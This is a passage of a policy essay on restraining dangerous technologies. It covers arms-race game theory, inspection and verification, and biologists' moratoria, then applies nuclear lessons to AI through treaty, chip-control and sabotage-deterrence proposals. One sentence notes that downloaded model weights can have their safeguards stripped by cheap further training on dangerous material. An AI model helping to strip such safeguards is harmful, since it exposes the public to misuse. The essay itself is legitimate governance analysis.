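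Suppliers have to negotiate the separation of peaceful and weapons work country by country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), American law requires a framework agreement, subject to review by Congress, before the United States can export reactors, their critical parts or fuel. Fuhrmann wanted suppliers to make customers renounce enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in its 2009 agreement with Washington. Saudi Arabia has resisted the same terms. The United States had earlier pressed it to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol too, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites reports that the deal might instead include a special arrangement between the two governments. The journal warns that other countries could use this precedent to ask for weaker inspections.

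## Why does restraint so often fail to halt development?

Arms races are expensive and often leave the states in them no safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. Rivals could in principle negotiate the balance of power an arms race would produce and save the money, but they seldom do. Even rivals that have agreed to limit nuclear weapons have mostly kept developing them.

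### Fear of being left behind

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a strong navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Similarly, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and his announcement made Soviet leaders treat their own hydrogen bomb project as more urgent.

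Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful may take a rival's objections as proof of guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson assured senators that the new NATO treaty threatened only countries planning an attack, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee "when no man pursueth". But leaders who understand the dilemma can still misjudge a rival. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to it that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

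A state that would survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. Jervis uses the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 as an example. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a time, while supporters expected a Soviet lead to be catastrophic. The two sides disagreed more about the consequences of losing the race than about the chance of losing it.

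Ignorance of a rival's progress makes these fears worse. The Manhattan Project raced against a German programme that was far behind, and in 1948 Soviet leaders expanded their hydrogen bomb work after Fuchs's report gave them an exaggerated idea of the American effort. Cautious officials tend to assume the worst, because overestimating a rival wastes money but underestimating it may lose a war.

### A game between two states

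Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, and the other state's values are the same.

| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but each fears being the only one to refrain. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, building alone is worth 2, both building is worth 1, and refraining alone is worth 0. If a state believes the other will refrain with probability *r*, refraining is worth 3*r* on average, and building is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Refraining is therefore the better choice only if *r* is greater than one half. Two peaceful states can end up in an arms race if each thinks the other is even slightly more likely to build than to refrain.

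Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better by chasing one himself.

If a monopoly on the weapon would let a state dominate its rival, the value of building alone might be 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, which is more than the 3*r* from refraining, whatever the other state does. Both states build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone cannot solve it, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would do better by building.

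Historians can sometimes tell which game leaders thought they were playing, though they cannot read these values from the archives. In Sakharov's account, Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness, which fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. The missile defence talks of 1972 were closer to a Stag Hunt, because each superpower expected the other to overwhelm any shield it built and so had little to gain from building alone.

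Both games assume a single decision. When states face the same choice repeatedly, each can answer cheating by ending its own restraint, so cooperation can be in both states' interest even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. The Baruch Plan's steps were too large, because one early survey could have revealed where Soviet uranium was, and the Soviet Union could not have taken that information back.

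### What detection and penalties change

Suppose the two states in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree to refrain. If one of them builds anyway, the other detects it with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*. (If both build, neither punishes the other.) Building alone is now worth 4 − *dF* on average, and refraining pays when

*r* × *d* × *F* ≥ 1.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 4, each state has to think the other at least 50 per cent likely to comply before it will comply itself. If the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the penalty has to rise to 20 to have the same effect. Baruch hoped to deter violations with severe and certain punishment, but the only severe punishment for a great power was war.

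A penalty also deters only if someone is willing to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Better inspection would not have solved this problem in North Korea's case. Inspectors found the false declaration within months, but the countries that could have punished North Korea considered the likely consequences too serious.

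Early detection helps even without a penalty, because the state that has kept its promise can start building too. Suppose that detection in time, which has probability *d*, always leads both states to build. Building alone is then worth 4 − 3*d*, and refraining while the other builds is worth *d* instead of 0.

| Chance of detecting a violation in time | How likely the other state must be to refrain |
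|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 3 | Refraining never pays |
| 1 in 3 | Certain |
| 1 in 2 | At least 50% |
| 4 in 5 | At least 12.5% |
| Certain | Any probability |

States don't need to trust each other to keep an agreement if they are certain to detect a violation early enough to catch up. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb would have required little trust, since other countries could probably have detected a test and the United States had atomic bombs to fall back on. Early detection is harder when a violator can finish most of the work in secret.

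In a Stag Hunt, verification only has to reassure each state that the other is showing restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this point about competition to build superintelligent AI, distinguishing verification from a binding commitment because verification leaves the payoffs unchanged. The value of agreement also limits how much of a burden either side will accept from inspection, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows with a similar game. With the payoffs used here, mutual restraint is worth 2 more than an arms race, so a state would refuse inspection if it expected inspection to reduce its payoff by more than 2.

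### Why inspectors are unwelcome

Inspectors' salaries and equipment cost little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main drawback of monitoring is what inspectors might learn. In their model, one state may arm, and the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or arming too. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, but it must reveal so little about the first state's weaknesses that the second would rather keep the agreement than exploit them. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

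States can verify an agreement without admitting inspectors if satellites, spies and newspapers provide enough information. If these sources do not, the agreement depends on finding a form of inspection that both sides can tolerate.

The model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was arming, an agreement would be possible however tempting the weapon was. The other side would notice cheating at once, so a cheater would do no better than it would have without an agreement, and both sides would save money while the agreement lasted. By this reasoning, a weapon's power does not by itself make it uncontrollable. But real inspectors nearly always learn more than whether a state is arming, and the argument assumes that the other side will respond promptly.

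Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. This office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. American intelligence officers had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. Many officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

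Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to agree on armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Checking air forces would have meant inspecting factories that also made civilian aircraft. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military supplies were. If France had learned this, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

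The superpowers found a form of inspection both could accept in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on medium-range missiles launched from land. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

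Coe and Vaynman's cases come from rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The evidence is more detailed for democracies than for the Soviet Union, because records of Soviet internal discussions are harder to obtain. Their argument also fits the 1946 negotiations well, since inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers.

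Research is harder to monitor than most later stages of a weapons program. A ban on producing fissile material requires inspectors at a few large plants, which work slowly and are difficult to disguise. A ban on making that material into bombs would require inspectors at many military bases, where a test of bomb components can look like ordinary work with explosives. The 2015 agreement with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Calculations on a laboratory's computers are even harder to observe. As a result, states tend to limit production, explosions and deployment, so scientists can often continue developing a weapon while their government keeps its promises.

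A few hidden warheads make little difference when each side is allowed to keep hundreds, but they could be decisive if everyone else has none. Complete abolition therefore requires much better monitoring than a limit such as New START's 1,550 deployed warheads.

### Telling weapons from civil technology

Vaynman and Volpe apply the same reasoning to dual-use technology. They first consider how easily outsiders can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. The harder the uses are to distinguish, the more inspection an agreement needs.

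They also consider how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. An inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or car factories, but one who examines a widely used technology, such as computer software, may learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements using intelligence or limited inspection |
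| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: no agreements limiting them |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" because states there need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Biological weapons have also belonged there since the 1950s, and the treaty that bans them has no verification system.

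Nuclear technology is hard to separate from weapons but has relatively few uses, and this made safeguards acceptable. When West Germany negotiated over the NPT in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear plants. They did not mention a risk to their armed forces, and they thought inspections would reassure Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb.

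A technology can become harder to restrain over time. Early satellites had few functions, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the 1970s, a single spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites for many tasks. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Soviet side wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian.

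A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets: missiles had gone into underground silos, while civilian space launchers had grown larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. Surveillance and rockets both changed within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

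Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of their 24 technologies into 29 episodes and judge that 23 strongly support their theory. That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because they assigned the categories themselves and some tests are easy to pass. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records only that no agreement exists and gives no sign that governments seriously sought one.

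### People and knowledge

Once a weapons programme exists, some of its staff have reasons to continue it whatever the rival does. Germany's defeat in 1945 removed the original purpose of the Los Alamos project, but Robert Wilson recalled that nobody there discussed leaving. Kennedy had to promise a vigorous programme of underground tests to win support for the partial test ban. Jervis observes that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake.

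In the Stag Hunt, a small domestic benefit is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose that jobs, budgets and prestige add 1 to the value of building, whatever the other state does. Building is now worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + *r*, and refraining is worthwhile only if the other state is certain to refrain. Domestic interests can also favour restraint. In Japan, the nuclear industry opposed a bomb that would have endangered its fuel supply. Bureaucracies can also slow development. In a survey for Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes delays in India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet missile force to political or bureaucratic infighting.

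Technical success makes further restraint harder. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. In 1951 a workable design for the hydrogen bomb removed the main doubt about it and most of the remaining opposition. Even after a plant is dismantled, rivals still know that it worked. A government that wants to prevent a weapon, and not just limit its numbers, therefore has most to gain from acting before anyone has demonstrated it.

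### Are technologies inevitable?

Some people conclude from this history that restraint is futile. Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes the version of this argument made by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Mechanize claims that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses, and points out that civilisations independently invented writing, irrigation and metalworking. It also makes the narrower claim that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. It argues that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but that they had no substitute for nuclear weapons.

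Drago answers that civilisations often failed to use what they knew. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though handcarts would have been useful. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Drago also objects that nobody could prove the claim wrong, because the claim's defenders can say that a technology's advantages were decisive if people build it and too small if they don't.

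Nuclear history supports Mechanize's claim about discovery. Three physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, and German scientists saw the potential of plutonium two months after Turner. The evidence is weaker on which countries build the weapons. Thirty-one countries explored nuclear weapons but only ten acquired them, though many others had the necessary industry. Mechanize could reply that American protection gave some of these countries a substitute. But then whether a weapon has a substitute depends partly on politics, which governments can change.

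Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that nobody can delay it, that nobody can redirect it, or that nobody can halt it. Delaying a technology means making it arrive later. Redirecting it means pursuing its benefits in a safer way, or building something else instead. Halting it means ensuring that nobody builds it for as long as it remains dangerous. Halting is by far the hardest, because everyone capable of building the technology has to hold back every year. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody would go ahead, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be about 79 per cent. Drago's best example, public support for renewable energy before it could compete on price, is a case of redirection, because it gave people an alternative to coal and oil but did not stop them from burning either.

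### Surveys of technologies left alone

Maas's survey contains examples of all three. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, a delay nobody intended. The United States launched copper needles into orbit in the 1960s to reflect radio signals, then abandoned the project as communications satellites offered a better method. The survey also includes the many nuclear weapons programmes that countries gave up.

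The causes of restraint are sometimes less clear than the outcomes. Maas credits treaties with ending American attempts to use the weather as a weapon during the Vietnam War. But the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods opened for signature. The treaty cannot have caused the decision to stop, though it may have helped keep the practice from returning.

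AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to profit substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others or ethical objections. It excludes technologies that people dropped because they were useless or too expensive. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, only three cases have been through a full investigation:

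| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards risked blame for harm but got little credit for benefits |

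Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He also finds that blocking a technology's use tends to slow its development. Until about 1970, nuclear power stations got cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build cheaply and safely. Critics of climate experiments said that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but their opposition prevented research that might have shown this.

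But norms can weaken suddenly. Few scientists published on reflecting sunlight until 2006, when the eminent climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote a paper on it. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold. He suspects that a taboo works less well in a field where many people have already built their careers.

Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone was really tempted. Faster vaccine trials would have benefited the public enormously, but he is unsure how much of that value a drug company could have captured. The cases also differ from an arms race. Italy lost money by giving up nuclear power, but this did not leave it militarily vulnerable to France, which kept its reactors. The three cases are good evidence that societies can forgo wealth, but much weaker evidence that states can resist building a weapon they fear a rival will build.

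### Counting what nobody built

We cannot tell from these surveys how often restraint works. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, all of which favour well-known examples, and it did not compile a matching list of failures. Maas warns that people easily forget abandoned proposals, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. Historians may also assume that an unbuilt technology could never have worked.

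The opposite mistake is to count every unbuilt technology as a success for restraint. Suppose engineers propose 100 dangerous technologies, of which 60 turn out to be useless. Governments build 30 of the other 40 and give up 10 because of the danger. The true rate of restraint among the useful technologies is therefore 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. A historian who knows about all 30 that governments built but only three of the 10 they gave up will estimate the rate at 9 per cent. Another who counts everything unbuilt as restraint will estimate it at 70 per cent.

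Many of the nuclear examples, such as radiological weapons and the 10,000-megaton bomb, belong among the useless 60 or close to them. Cases are more informative when the technology clearly worked or seemed likely to, somebody wanted it, and records from the time show why people held back.

### Two appeals by biologists

Biologists have twice tried to restrain promising research before it had caused a disaster. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease or spread genes linked to cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, and scientists generally complied.

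About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the research but keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stricter safety precautions. Some precautions were biological, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the risks were smaller than people had feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

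Asilomar briefly delayed some research and redirected much of it into safer forms. Agreement was easier to reach than it would have been on a nuclear pause in 1939, because only a small number of laboratories could do the work and they were not trying to win a war. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the scientists' agreement did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from secretly beginning to apply genetic engineering to its weapons programme in those same years.

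The more recent appeal seeks a halt. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. In principle, scientists could eventually build a whole bacterium from reversed molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to respond properly to a mirror infection. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror ones, which might therefore spread unchecked. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells. The group asked funders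 not to support creating them, but wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

Conditions for this appeal are unusually good. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company depended on selling them and no laboratory had demonstrated one. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which can be made without the bacteria. A state would also gain little from being the first or only one to create mirror bacteria, because they could infect its own people and crops.

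Deciding where the research should stop is harder. Scientists have since debated whether to allow work on a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make long mirror molecules for drugs much more easily than chemists can, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The nuclear advisers of 1949 faced a similar difficulty when they supported boosted fission weapons and opposed the hydrogen bomb. Scientists have held back so far, but this is weak evidence that the appeal will succeed, because they did not yet know how to make a mirror bacterium when they agreed not to make one.

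## Does the nuclear case apply to artificial intelligence?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four problem areas:

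- Governing a powerful technology while it is still new. Ord, for example, infers from the spying at Los Alamos that a leading AI developer could not keep its key ideas secret for long. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety research until just before very powerful AI arrives.
- Managing rivalry between states. In one model, which combines an arms race with a race for patents, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.
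- Designing treaties and international institutions, often with the IAEA as the model.
- Regulating safety within a country. Some researchers want AI companies to demonstrate that risks stay below a fixed limit, a principle they take from nuclear safety rules.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for radical ideas that might otherwise seem absurd. It is also useful to learn why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. But Hatz included only works that used the nuclear record to make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors had presumably already decided the comparison was worth making. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it leads them to good advice.

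### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Restraint for AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Somewhat harder, and getting harder |
| Visible tests | Explosions | None | Harder |
| Separable civil use | Partly | Hardly at all | Harder |
| Who does the research | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies | Harder in some ways, easier in others |
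| Copying the result | Needs plants and materials | Needs only a computer file | Much harder |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Disputed | Harder |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust it to fit its data, and the most advanced models require thousands of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments could therefore watch a few factories, much as inspectors watch enrichment plants. But once chips leave the factory, they are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. The AI Frontiers guest article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China.

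A limit on chips also weakens over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100 times as many calculations as a treaty allows. At that rate, developers could build it within the limit after a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. Bomb designers cannot keep reducing the plutonium they need in this way.

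Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but an AI experiment produces no such signal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

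Inspectors who gained access to an AI model would still have trouble judging what harm it could do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check, such as the neutron readings that identified banned Soviet missiles. Researchers have no comparable, generally accepted way to assess an AI model.

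AI has no clear line between its peaceful and dangerous uses like the one in nuclear technology, where a country can run a power station on imported fuel without owning the plants that make weapons material. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design medicines and could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. AI also has uses throughout the economy, so by Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning it seems to belong with cyber weapons in their "dead zone", where states cannot safely allow the inspections an agreement would need. Halting AI would also sacrifice more than halting nuclear power would, since nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

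Private companies lead AI research. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A company that stops may lose its customers and investors to a rival, and governments cannot end the research by closing a programme of their own. But the leading companies are well known and sell their products openly, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough to monitor. Monitoring them will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because copies of a program are much harder to find than people.

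AI research produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy can run on suitable computers. Bill Joy feared in 2000 that new technologies would require only knowledge to use, and published weights come close to that. Many models a generation behind the best are free to download. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training a model a little further on dangerous material. North Korea needed reactors and years of work to make its first bomb, even with foreign training. Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product, although running many copies of a large model still takes a lot of chips.

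Hiroshima and the later hydrogen bomb tests showed everyone what nuclear weapons do. Vermeer observed in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war, and doubted that the public would ever fear the two in the same way. Specialists also disagree about the danger of AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Agreement about the danger matters because it affects what states will accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks governments accepted the IAEA's unprecedented inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Such agreement is not enough on its own, since most governments feared the atomic bomb in 1946 and the Baruch Plan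 still failed.

AI's military value also grows by degrees. The AI Frontiers article contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even one crude bomb changes a country's position. A state that is slightly behind in AI may therefore be in less danger than one without a bomb, which would make waiting safer. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be an exception if the first country to build it gained a lasting advantage. States that expect this are in the position of those who supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because they thought the United States could not recover from a Soviet lead.

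### A treaty to stop the most advanced AI

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want a treaty that would restrict AI research directly. They think developers are not on track to make AI reliably pursue the aims people intend, a problem known as alignment, before they build superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They reject a pause by one country because others would continue. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country might take a couple of years to catch up if both the United States and China stopped.

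Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would rule out training even on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could still use existing models and develop specialised AI for uses such as self-driving cars. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban some research into better methods, which would otherwise steadily weaken the limit on calculations.

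This ban on research would be the hardest part for inspectors to check. A laboratory could legally keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and half that computing power was enough to develop about half the methods in Scher's example. He therefore relies heavily on people. His list of 28 possible measures includes rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations, and inspectors who work permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power stations since 1978. It also includes reviewing papers before publication, as Gregory Breit's committee did in 1940, though Scher's aim is to stop the research rather than hide it from an enemy.

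Scher guesses informally that making such research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years of secret research would achieve what the field now does in between five weeks and a year. Scher calls the estimate speculative. It also seems to fit companies and universities better than governments, which could run a secret programme without fearing their own police.

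The draft treaty faces some of the difficulties that defeated the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. China might instead object that the treaty preserves this lead by letting Americans keep using the better models they already have. Finke estimates the lead at about seven months, much less than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs, so there is less of a lead to argue about. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they propose starting with transparency and working toward the treaty in stages.

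They also expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, which raises the question of how it would end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. A treaty on AI would need such conditions more than the NPT does, because its members would be giving up large benefits for as long as it lasted. Governments might reject the verdict of an expert council appointed to decide when AI was safe, and companies could spend the time before a set expiry date preparing to race again. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest-built large data centre took to complete.

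### Controlling chips

Governments could also control the equipment instead of research itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that draws on the NPT and the IAEA. Manufacturers would build limits into chips, for instance by making them require a valid licence to work. A worldwide register would track chips from factory to user, sellers would check their customers' identities, and governments would limit exports and production. Together these measures would stop anyone from training a model above a set size. An expert panel would lower this limit as methods improved.

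These controls would restrict the spread of chips to limit what researchers can build. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware is not ready and that governments have not agreed to any of the controls. The controls would also do little about models that people have already released.

Another proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", copies the bargain of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep chips from countries that stayed out. Hatz notes the complaint that this could divide the world into countries with and without advanced AI, much as the NPT divided it over nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's programme also helped India obtain plutonium, using a reactor that Canada had supplied and could not take back. The comparison is limited here because a country that lets others use its AI model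 over the internet can later cut off access.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. According to Vermeer, the rules in force in 2023 aimed to maintain the American advantage in AI. Such rules may slow a rival, but they are not research restraint, because the country that imposes them does not limit its own work. They could also make a treaty harder to reach if China saw worldwide chip controls as a continuation of them.

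### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, expect states to restrain one another through threats. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence and gain permanent dominance. Each would sabotage such a project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed.

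The threat would limit research once a project came close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare chips to fissile material and want to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want many of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify that the others had stopped.

The lack of verification is a problem for their plan too. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and submarines can retaliate after it has happened. A state that wants to stop superintelligence has to act beforehand, based on whatever its spies can learn about a rival's progress. It may act too late for the threat to work, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary commercial project. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection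 based on game theory. It argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whatever anyone recommends, so the task is to find measures that keep this temptation from causing a crisis.

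That reply is persuasive as a prediction. However, the closest nuclear parallel is the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, not the standoff between the superpowers. The attacks damaged the plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, because the developers might keep copies of the weights elsewhere and continue at a site unknown to foreign intelligence.

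### Rules on use, and resilience

The AI Frontiers article rejects the non-proliferation model altogether. By its account, the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make advanced chips themselves, so export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it. The article recommends regulating how AI is used, building on bodies that already set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

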